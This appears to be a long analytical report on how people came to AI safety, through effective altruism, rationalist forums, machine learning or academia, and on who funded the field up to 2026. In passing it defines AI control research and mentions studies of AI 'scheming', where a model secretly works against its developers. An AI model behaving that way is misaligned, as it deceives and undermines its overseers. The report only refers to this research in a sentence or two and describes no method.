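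Many of Kurzweil's readers expected powerful AI and were simply excited about it, but Legg also worried about safety early on. In a blog post written before DeepMind was founded, he suggested backing several promising teams and concentrating on safety once one of them began to make serious progress. His interest in AI came too early for a charity founded in 2007 to have plausibly prompted it.

Legg is also hard to place among the other routes. LessWrong did not exist when he made his forecast, so "rationalist" is the wrong word for him, although LessWrong interviewed him in 2011. He took a doctorate in AI, but only after a popular book had persuaded him that AI was about to matter. Marcus Hutter supervised Legg and later Leike, which suggests a small academic route into AI safety existed alongside the charities and forums, though Leike's reasons for taking it are unknown.

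Christiano is the clearest example of someone who moved between the communities. He won a silver medal at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at MIT and then began a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism*, written while Christiano was a graduate student, mentions him and Steinhardt among the impressive people its author had met through LessWrong. It describes both as seriously interested in effective altruism and says that Christiano had thought a lot about "rational altruism".

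This is second-hand, and it doesn't establish what first brought either of them to LessWrong. They might already have been reading about charity. The same post's author was following GiveWell before starting to read LessWrong, which they did because some of its posts on utilitarianism appealed to them. If Christiano or Steinhardt had done the same, "probably not" would be the wrong code.

The table counts Christiano under institutional descent because he advised Open Philanthropy, but he seems to have influenced the funder more than it influenced him. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records that the funder's staff spoke to him while they were still investigating AI risk, and he was explaining the subject to them. A test that treats every tie to a funder as evidence of the funder's influence will get the direction of influence wrong in cases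 like this.

### Dario Amodei and the Anthropic founders

Dario Amodei is the only person on the three lists with clear early ties to global health charity. His sister has said he was a fan of GiveWell around 2007 or 2008. He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge.

During those years Amodei was training as a scientist. According to Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* (2024), he received its graduate fellowship in 2007 and its thesis prize in 2011, for work on neural circuits. He then did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school and aimed to become a professor, as he says in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. By 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI. That year he appeared on 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* and advised listeners on how to start careers in machine learning.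 He and Christiano were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and for a time they shared a house with Karnofsky.

Dario Amodei could be described as an example of the global health route, a GiveWell supporter who became an AI safety leader within a decade. He could also be described as a neuroscientist who moved into machine learning, noticed that the systems might be dangerous and happened to care about charity. Both descriptions fit the known dates, which don't include when he began to worry about AI. Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, traces his sense of direction to a personal tragedy, which doesn't belong to any of the four routes.

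The other founders may also have been generous before they worked on AI, but their best-known pledge doesn't show this. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, which they could only do after founding it, when they were all already working on AI.

### Whether leaders differ from everyone else

If Gleiberman is right that effective altruism's leaders cared about AI before their recruits did, leaders should be less likely than ordinary researchers to have started in global health.

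The lists differ in that direction, but only slightly. None of the five leaders with a usable first contact started in global health, compared with one of Bergal's nine early-career accounts. Hobbhahn and Kidd appear in both groups, though, and without them the comparison is none of three against one of seven, which is too few people to support any conclusion.

The EA Survey gives a better benchmark. Roughly three in ten of the effective altruists who favoured the long-term future in 2019 had probably started with global poverty. If the same were true of leaders, five picked at random would include nobody from global health about 17% of the time. That is often enough that leaders and followers could have come from the same backgrounds, and these five were not picked at random.

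Timing could also produce a difference between leaders and less prominent people without any hidden agenda, because leaders tend to have been in a field longer. GiveWell, founded in 2007, could have recruited someone who became interested in AI in 2012, but not someone who became interested before it existed. A proper test of Gleiberman's claim would compare leaders with less prominent people who entered the field in the same years.

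The answer also depends on the kind of leader. Karnofsky would have been on the third list if it had included the people who built the field's main funder, Open Philanthropy, which McAleese counts among the non-technical organisations. Adding him would raise the number of clear cases under earlier work or donations from one to two. In 2025 the trust that oversees Anthropic's public mission included Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl, who runs a charity that GiveWell has long supported. Neither is a safety researcher, but it would not be surprising if people from global health had more often become funders and overseers than heads of research teams, since evaluating charities prepares people much better for making grants than for training neural networks.

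### Memory, reputation and people who left

Karnofsky is unusually careful about his memory. He describes his first reaction to AI risk "as I recall", and isn't entirely sure why he started thinking harder about MIRI in 2011. His account can be checked against the conversation with Tallinn and his own 2012 critique, but most people left no such records. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made his forecast more than two decades earlier, but the LessWrong interview that recorded it dates from 2011. His decision to start a doctorate in 2003 makes the earlier date believable, but doesn't show what he thought about safety at the time.

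People also tell these stories for a purpose. Karnofsky was explaining to the public why a large philanthropic organisation had started putting money into AI. A journalist profiling the head of a company worth billions is more likely to ask about his character and childhood than whether he was reading GiveWell's blog or LessWrong in 2009.

Leaders have had good reason to play down any connection with effective altruism since 2022, when Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light and damaged the movement's name. He had been an early investor in Anthropic. In a 2025 interview, Daniela Amodei said she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Elsewhere she compared the relationship to sharing some of a party's ideology without belonging to the party. Critics found this evasive, given her brother's pledge and her marriage to Karnofsky. But she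 could agree with much of the movement and be married to one of its best-known figures without considering herself a member.

Ties to effective altruism can also cause trouble for people in government. In March 2024, a news report citing anonymous sources said that staff at the American standards agency NIST were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to its AI Safety Institute, because of his connection to the movement. He got the job the following month. Episodes like this may make researchers reluctant to tell interviewers that they started out in global health charity.

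Interviews since 2022 will therefore tend to understate the global health route, and probably the rationalist route too, because the public often treats the two communities as one. Older accounts tend to overstate the global health route, because a researcher who wanted a job or a grant from an effective altruist in 2015 had an incentive to mention an early enthusiasm for GiveWell. Records of what people did are more reliable than either. Dario Amodei's pledge is better evidence than anything he or his sister says about the movement now, although it can't show why he went into AI.

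Some leaders are missing because their organisations have closed. The Future of Humanity Institute shut in 2024, so a list of current heads leaves out Bostrom, who ran it for most of the field's history and whose book drew in Hobbhahn and helped to change Karnofsky's mind. The 2016 paper's author list does not have this problem, because authorship is permanent. But none of the lists could include someone who came to AI safety from a poverty charity in 2014, found the work too speculative and went back.

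## Counting those who came from machine learning

Most technical AI safety researchers know how to train a neural network, and many have a doctorate in machine learning or a related subject. But people with the same training can have very different reasons for using it on safety, so we can't conclude from their training alone that the field grew out of machine learning.

In a hypothetical group of 100 technical researchers, 90 have machine-learning training. Thirty of them learned it because they were already worried about AI. Another 40 were studying machine learning when they became worried through a book, a friend or a forum. The other 20 became worried through their own work on AI systems. Although 90% of the group has the training, only 20% came to AI safety through machine learning.

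### Training and motive

*How to become an AI safety researcher* describes the careers of eleven people, several of whom were still finishing doctorates at the time. All eleven had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and almost all had at least started a doctorate, often in machine learning. All eleven also knew effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or the other. Five of the careers show how differently training and motive can combine:

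| Person | Technical training | What led to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Doctorate in AI | Read the Harry Potter story in 2016 and *Superintelligence* in 2017, then changed his topic and supervisor |
| William Saunders | Computer science, then machine learning at Google | Read rationalist and effective altruist writing as a student |
| Ethan Perez | Computer science, then a doctorate | 80,000 Hours suggested machine-learning research; he moved towards safety during the doctorate |
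| Ondrej Bajgar | Mathematics, then machine learning at IBM | A Wait But Why article convinced him AI mattered; AI conferences later made him worry |
| Vael Gates | Doctorate in neuroscience | Models of cognition led to a Berkeley research centre, where Gates met effective altruism and AI safety |

Turner changed direction because of a book about superintelligence, and Saunders had read rationalist forums before he learned machine learning. Perez took up machine learning after reading 80,000 Hours, so his training is partly a product of effective altruism. On a CV, all three would look like machine-learning recruits.

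Bajgar comes closest to the machine-learning route. He was worried to see a field moving quickly while few people in it thought about the long-term effects, but the blog post that first interested him in AI drew heavily on Bostrom. Gates moved in the opposite direction, from a university centre into the communities, though he prefers not to be called an AI safety researcher.

The eleven are not a random sample. The interviews were a project of Nonlinear, an organisation with close ties to effective altruism, and it would have found people it already knew more easily than a robustness researcher at a car company. That all eleven knew these communities is therefore not a fair estimate of how many researchers do. The cases do show that training in machine learning is poor evidence that someone came to AI safety through machine learning.

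Machine-learning training also seldom led to safety work by itself, at least until recently. Gates later interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. If most researchers hadn't heard of it, their courses and laboratories can't have been introducing many people to it. The same analysis found that machine-learning researchers who had thought more about human-level AI in 2022 were more concerned about it. Thinking about the subject may have made them more concerned, or they may have thought about it more because they were already concerned.

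### How many papers count as AI safety

Publications can reveal researchers whom the community's own surveys miss. The largest count is *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. It found about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312% over that period.

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* deliberately defines AI safety broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes robustness to noisy data, explainability, and bias, as well as alignment. ETO's staff labelled examples by hand, then trained a model to apply the definition to millions of articles. The rules usually leave out research agendas, so even the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not qualify.

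Under this definition, large universities and technology companies produce the most articles. ETO's *AI safety* puts Carnegie Mellon first for 2019 to 2024, with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, has 93. LessWrong and GiveWell probably had little to do with most of this work.

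*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, reaches a similar conclusion from far fewer papers. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and found 2,666 candidates. They added 117 by following references from eleven influential papers, and kept 383 after screening. The largest of eight groups dealt with noise and outliers in data, while the smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

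The search helped produce this result. Papers had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in statistics and engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Their review is good evidence that a large body of safety research exists outside the older communities, but it can't show how the two compare in size.

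A narrower count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, treating safety as separate from fairness, general reliability and truthfulness, and labelled 2,328 as safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting the last of that year's conferences.

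This study also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one, or 16%. The search missed an estimated tenth or so of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. Papers with these ties are far more numerous than they were in 2019, but researchers elsewhere account for most of the growth in safety papers.

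That is the best quantitative evidence for the machine-learning route, but it could mislead in either direction. The list of tracked organisations includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, many of whose researchers have no connection to effective altruism. But a doctoral student who read LessWrong for years and then wrote a paper at an ordinary university would count as an outsider. Like the institutional descent test, an affiliation records where someone works.

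Counting conference papers also misses much of the older communities' work. The three conferences accepted only 9 papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and 27 on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Researchers in both areas often publish online instead.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared universities with companies, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. From January 2020 to March 2025, the universities it covered produced the equivalent of 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, and the companies produced 255. Safety made up 20% of the companies' output and 14% of the universities'. Universities do much of this research, but these counts don't show how many of the researchers came from machine learning, because a professor's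 paper may have an author who came to safety through a student effective altruism group.

### Why the definition decides the share

The counts differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

| Count | Years | What it includes | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | Alignment, robustness, explainability, bias and more | About 45,000 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2019–2026 | Safety at three conferences, without fairness or general reliability | 2,328 |
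| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Up to November 2023 | Mainly peer-reviewed work that passed a manual screening | 383 |

About 600 of the conference papers, roughly a quarter, had a tie to a tracked organisation or funder. Six hundred papers would be just over 1% of ETO's 45,000, although the two counts cover different years and the communities also published papers elsewhere.

The effect is the same when counting people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 researchers came to safety through effective altruism or the rationalists, and that 450 of them work on deception, control and the alignment of very capable systems. If the field includes only the 600 people who work on those problems, the two communities supplied 75% of it. If it also includes 1,400 people who study interpretability and present-day safeguards, the share falls to 25% (500 of 2,000). If it includes another 18,000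 who work on robustness and fairness, the share falls to 2.5%.

All three percentages could be correct. People who say effective altruists dominate AI safety and people who call them a tiny minority may be using different definitions. The conference count is closer than ETO's to a count of research meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, since a method for correcting noisy labels in medical images rarely has that purpose.

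### Two groups of researchers who seldom write together

Including fairness and bias would bring in AI ethics, which studies the harm AI systems already do, especially to disadvantaged groups. Its researchers rarely work with safety researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search and a check by a language model narrowed these to 6,442, almost evenly divided between safety and ethics, with about a tenth in both.

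The study then linked co-authors, keeping only those with at least two papers. It found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, significantly more than in randomised versions of the network. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

The fields are less divided than the headline figure suggests. About half of the authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their record. The study also stresses that the best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that concentration comes from a few very prolific people, as it would in many sciences. Without a comparison, such as one between computer vision and speech recognition, it is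 hard to know whether 83.1% is unusual for two specialisms.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers and had a language model score how far each one dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and found only 59 that seriously tried to connect the two fields. The ethics papers came from two conferences, but many of the safety papers came from 35 known laboratories and researchers, so the safety set leans towards established groups.

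Neither study asked authors how they had entered their field. The studies do show that a very broad definition would add thousands of people who have little contact with the organisations and forums where the surveys found their respondents, so the survey results may not apply to them.

### Russell, Bengio and Hinton

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the best-known examples of the machine-learning route. They were eminent AI researchers long before they became known for warning about AI. All three signed a 2015 open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts over 8,000 signatures and treats the letter as the work of AI researchers. But the Future of Life Institute, whose founders included MIRI's supporter Jaan Tallinn, organised the letter. Daniel Dewey, one of Russell's two co-authors on the accompanying research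 agenda, worked at Bostrom's institute.

Russell turned to safety first. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, the standard one in the field, he and Peter Norvig briefly discussed what would happen if AI succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls telling a London audience in 2013 that superintelligent AI might be the biggest event in the future of humanity. He came to think it was a mistake to build AI in the usual way, by giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as possible. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Gates later encountered the subject.

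Russell's 2013 talk came a year before *Superintelligence*, so that book can't have started his interest. But rationalist writing had already reached him. The third edition of his textbook with Norvig, from about 2010, discusses Yudkowsky's proposals for friendly AI, and Russell must have known of the passage even if Norvig wrote it. His account fits someone who had long had the question in mind and found that others had been working on it, rather than a convert or a complete outsider.

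Hinton's change of mind is easier to date. According to a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Hinton discussed the dangers of AI with him at a conference in 2015. Hinton thought dangerous AI was decades away, and he continued his research. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and told reporters he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people but no longer believed it would take that long.

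Hinton said his reason came from his own research. He had been trying to make computers that learn more like brains, and came to suspect that digital systems already learn better. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, which people can't do. Bostrom's arguments had been available to Hinton for at least eight years, but it was new evidence about the machines that persuaded him.

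Bengio endorsed *Human Compatible*, so he knew Russell's argument by 2019. By his own account, he did not change course until the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or longer to between 5 and 20 years. He has also spoken of fear for his children and grandchild. He then moved his research towards safety, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI without goals of its own.

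Bengio and Hinton heard the arguments about AI risk years before acting on them, so classifying researchers by first contact would place them partly in the older communities. Classifying them by decisive influence places them in machine learning, which seems better because hearing the arguments had not changed their work. Yet when they did become worried, they found a developed set of arguments and an existing group of specialists, which Hinton at least might not have produced alone.

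### Newcomers in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT affected many less famous people too. Ryan Kidd of MATS said on Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the field had grown because more people were exposed to AI, and that safety research "really kicked into gear" after ChatGPT. He also said better models made new kinds of research possible. Both changes would draw in people who had never joined an effective altruism group.

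MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,184 four cohorts earlier. Over the first four of these five cohorts, the share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28%, while the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. The accompanying commentary instead describes a trend towards fewer formal credentials, possibly because it relies on the summer 2026 figures. Those put the doctoral share at 8%, but they are unreliable because they add up to only 75% of applicants.

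A rising doctoral share among applicants suggests that more people now arrive with research training, but it doesn't show whether that training was in machine learning or what the applicants had been reading.

Technical skill is also a poor clue to MATS fellows' motives, because the program selects for it. For its largest research track, the score that decided who advanced in 2026 gave 50% of the weight to research skills and 35% to technical execution, half of which was machine-learning engineering. Anyone who gets through is likely to be technically strong, whether they came from global health charity, LessWrong or a computer science degree.

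MATS also asked applicants to rank AI risks and compared their answers with a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the best-matching fifth and 3.8% of those in the worst-matching fifth. The number of different kinds of AI safety activity applicants had already done, such as courses and research programmes, predicted almost nothing.

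An outsider can therefore get in without a long history in the field, but it helps to see the risks as the field does. If the reference ranking puts loss of control near the top, as seems likely, a robustness researcher who worries more about bias would be at a disadvantage. Ability could also explain part of the difference, since stronger applicants may have read more about AI risk before applying.

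The technical requirement is not universal. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, one fellow reports having had no machine-learning experience when accepted to work with OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026. This is only one case, but AI coding tools may make such cases more common.

Employers reveal less about their staff's routes into AI safety, and none of those mentioned here seems to have published a breakdown. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and LawZero among the groups that would work with its 120 fellows, so a company, a government body and Bengio's new organisation now draw on the same pool. Transformer reports that METR, which tests advanced models, has hired both from leading AI companies and from organisations such as 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving.

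MATS also interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. The field can't train such people quickly, and established machine-learning researchers are the obvious candidates, so machine learning may supply a larger share of senior staff in the next few years than it has so far.

Universities are producing more candidates. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that academia was "not hurting for students". Today a student may choose a safety project because a supervisor offers one, and have no tie to either of the older communities, which was very unlikely in 2015.

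### The dispute over separation from universities

For most of the field's history, academics avoided it. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to the way people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. A machine-learning researcher who wanted to work on existential risk full time often had to join an organisation that effective altruists or rationalists had built.

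Critics think this separation has damaged the research. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and rediscover existing methods. A group of researchers has compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, with research 50 years ago by scientists who hoped to find language in chimpanzees and read too much into what they saw. Safety researchers who expect dangerous behaviour could make the same mistake, particularly if their reviewers are friends who expect it too.

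Insiders share some of these worries. Insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument were among the most common criticisms of the safety movement in the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*. The interviewees had all accepted that AI might be an existential risk, so hostility to the cause can't explain their answers.

Defenders say universities are too slow and too poor for this work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Training a leading model costs far more than a computer science department can spend. Peer review in machine learning is also unreliable, because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots. Researchers of every kind now post papers online first, and those who post on LessWrong may get better criticism within a day.

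This is a good reason to publish quickly but a weaker one for avoiding outside reviewers altogether, because researchers can post a result at once and submit it to a conference later, as most machine-learning researchers do. Krueger found that safety researchers outside universities gave more mundane reasons for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes turning informal habits, such as sharing ideas on forums, into formal requirements, such as publishing research materials, so that outsiders can understand and challenge the community's claims.

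The separation also distorts any count of how many researchers came by each route. When nearly all the full-time jobs were in organisations that the older communities had founded or funded, a researcher whose worries came entirely from machine learning would soon have had the colleagues, grants and LessWrong account of someone from those communities. The opposite error is more likely now, because someone who was drawn in by Yudkowsky at sixteen can take a safety doctorate at an ordinary university and appear to have come from machine learning.

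## Tracing where the money came from

For years a handful of donors paid for most of the full-time AI safety jobs outside large companies. Some people say technology fortunes built the field and others say charity evaluators did, but they are often talking about the same grants. Each grant can be traced to the business that made the money, the institution that chose where to give it, and the ideas that led the donor to give.

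The three origins of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's grants are quite different. Their fortune comes mostly from Facebook, and they give it away through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell. A grant they make to an AI safety group is therefore tech wealth if we classify it by fortune, but charity evaluation if by institution. Classifying it by ideas is harder, because the couple may have learned to give carefully from one set of ideas and been convinced about AI by another.

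Small gifts can be just as mixed, combining wealth from an AI company with persuasion from the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader of the post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* replied that it had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate quickly.

### The main donors up to 2022

MIRI's early money came from technology investors who were already interested in AI safety. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of its best-known backers, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype was supporting it by 2011. GiveWell did not recommend MIRI. Global health charity played no visible part in these gifts.

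In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which used it to run a grant competition for research on keeping AI beneficial. Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, so he had encountered writing about existential risk before he donated. His fortune came from online payments, electric cars and rockets.

Good Ventures' money arrived the same year. A short profile, *Cari Tuna*, dates Open Philanthropy's first donation of more than $1 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI to 2015. That money went to the Future of Life Institute's competition, which Musk had already funded. Open Philanthropy later gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. By about 2024, it had given roughly $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of its total giving.

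Tallinn has said that Yudkowsky's essays drew him to AI risk. In 2019 he began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks a panel of part-time recommenders to judge applications. One of its two board members, Andrew Critch, helped found the Center for Applied Rationality. Manifund's regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that SFF distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Tallinn's fortune began with Skype, but he also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, so some of the money he gives to AI safety may come from those investments.

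The largest single gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. That year he also gave MIRI about $4 million, and an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million. Buterin's gift to the institute would dominate any all-time list of donors, but it is a poor guide to annual funding. The eight grants on the institute's 2025 list total $7.08 million, though the institute also pays for its own staff and campaigns.

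Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. His fortune came from cryptocurrency, but effective altruists ran the fund, and their movement had shaped his plan to earn money and give it away. His exchange went bankrupt on 11 November, and many groups that had received money in the preceding three months had to return it. Open Philanthropy helped some of these groups, and in early 2023 it lifted a pause on new funding commitments for work on catastrophic risks.

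Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell. The assets later regained half of the loss. The field's two largest sources of money therefore shrank within a year because of a falling share price and the fraud at FTX, rather than a change in donors' views about AI.

### How Good Ventures came to fund AI safety

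Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008 to start the software company Asana. The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* reports that Forbes named him the world's youngest self-made billionaire in 2011, when he was 27. Around that time, Tuna quit her job as a Wall Street Journal reporter to work out how to give most of the money away.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Cari Tuna*, the couple signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth, in December 2010. Around that time Tuna read Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, learned about GiveWell from it, and soon met Karnofsky. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, and Good Ventures was making substantial grants by December.

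Other advisers had told Cari Tuna to support whatever she felt strongly about. She said in Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* (2025) that she had found few people who were rigorous about how to do the most good. *Facebook Fortune*, a press profile published about ten years earlier, when she was 30, is consistent with her account and describes her returning repeatedly to GiveWell in 2011 and 2012.

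The partnership produced GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell that could consider any cause, including ones without strong evidence. It became Open Philanthropy and separated from GiveWell in 2017. Early on, according to Open Philanthropy, staff got grants approved by emailing Tuna.

Karnofsky, who ran the project, was not yet persuaded about AI. In a published conversation from 2014, he said he could see how to do a lot of good in Africa but not in the far future. He told Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that more than half of his later change of mind came from continuing to think about the subject. Most of the rest came from progress in AI, which made the risks easier to imagine concretely. He also said that the effective altruism community had introduced him to the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history. Rationalists had already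 told him about AI risk.

### Philanthropic funding in 2025

The latest full year with usable figures is 2025. Besides Coefficient Giving, SFF and the Future of Life Institute, the main funders were:

- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and has close ties to effective altruism;
- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, several of whose founders came from effective altruist organisations;
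- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started in 2023 to make quick grants;
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy;
- Manifund, a platform where donors can fund projects directly or let others choose for them;
- the Long-Term Future Fund, which started inside the Centre for Effective Altruism and closed in August 2026.

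The amounts below come from Manifund, except SFF's, which is smaller than Manifund's figure. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put AI at 86% of that year's recommendations, or about $30 million. "Unknown" means no clear public statement settled the question.

| Funder | Amount | Source of the fortune | Who chose the grants | What persuaded the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | Technology: mostly Facebook | Charity evaluators: grew out of GiveWell | Global health for giving in general, less clear for AI |
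| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Several donors | Effective altruists | Unknown |
| SFF | $30 million | Technology: Skype and investments | Partly rationalist network | Yudkowsky's writing |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Unknown | Effective altruists | Unknown |
| AISTOF | $15 million | Several donors | Former investment manager | Unknown |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Technology: Google | Science foundation | Unknown |
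| Future of Life Institute | $7 million | Mostly cryptocurrency | Its own staff | Unknown |
| Manifund | $6 million | Several donors | Donors and people they trust | Unknown |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1 million | Several donors | Effective altruists | Unknown |
| Total | $568 million | | | |

Converting the table into shares gives a very different answer for each origin:

| Origin | Global health or GiveWell | Other effective altruism | Rationalist | Technology or cryptocurrency | Other or unknown |
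|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the fortune | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Who chose the grants | 72% | 16% | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| What led the giver to look for effective causes | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| What convinced the giver about AI | 0% | Up to 72% | 5% | 0% | At least 23% |

Tracing fortunes will always produce the zeros in the first row, because charities and web forums don't create billionaires. The 80% is a minimum, because some of the money from unnamed donors must also have come from technology.

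The second row is the best single figure for the global health route, but it classifies money by the institution the funder grew out of. Coefficient Giving has been independent of GiveWell since 2017, and many of the staff who chose its AI grants in 2025 never worked there. Someone who thinks the connection had lapsed by then could move the whole 72% into the next column, which would put effective altruism at 88% and global health at zero.

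The 2025 total is rough. Some money appears twice because one funder's grant can pass through another. Coefficient Giving's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, its share falls from 72% to 67%. Coefficient Giving also counts multi-year grants, such as $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact over three years, in the year it made them. On the other hand, its public database leaves out some grants, and the table omits most individual donors.

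Coefficient Giving's own estimate gives a rough check. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. The 2025 total falls inside this range even though funding grew quickly between the two years, so Coefficient Giving was probably counting some donors that the table misses.

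All-time totals are even less certain. *Announcing Trace* introduced a database that tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in August 2026. Manifund, which runs the database, put the figure at $3.5 billion by 1 November. Donors don't usually give $700 million that quickly, so most of the increase probably came from older or newly estimated grants. Manifund says that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses.

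Even complete records would not show whose money paid for which researcher, because organisations can pool money from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's backers, so a single salary there can come from fortunes made at Facebook, Google and Skype.

### New money in 2026

The funders in Manifund's digest expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. Coefficient Giving plans to give $1 billion of that, or 54%, across all its work on catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Its public database and announcements together showed about $527 million for the year by the start of November, some of it payable over two years.

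New donors are also arriving from outside Silicon Valley. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, planned to give about $100 million in 2026. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September, to be spent over three to seven years.

Moskovitz has also started giving through other people's institutions. He provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn provided the rest. He also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a funding scheme from the people who run LessWrong. Its evaluators include Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Nate Soares of MIRI. This is a marked change, because by early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several rationalist organisations, including LessWrong and MIRI. Moskovitz's Facebook money can now reach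 AI safety through rationalists, without passing through an organisation descended from GiveWell.

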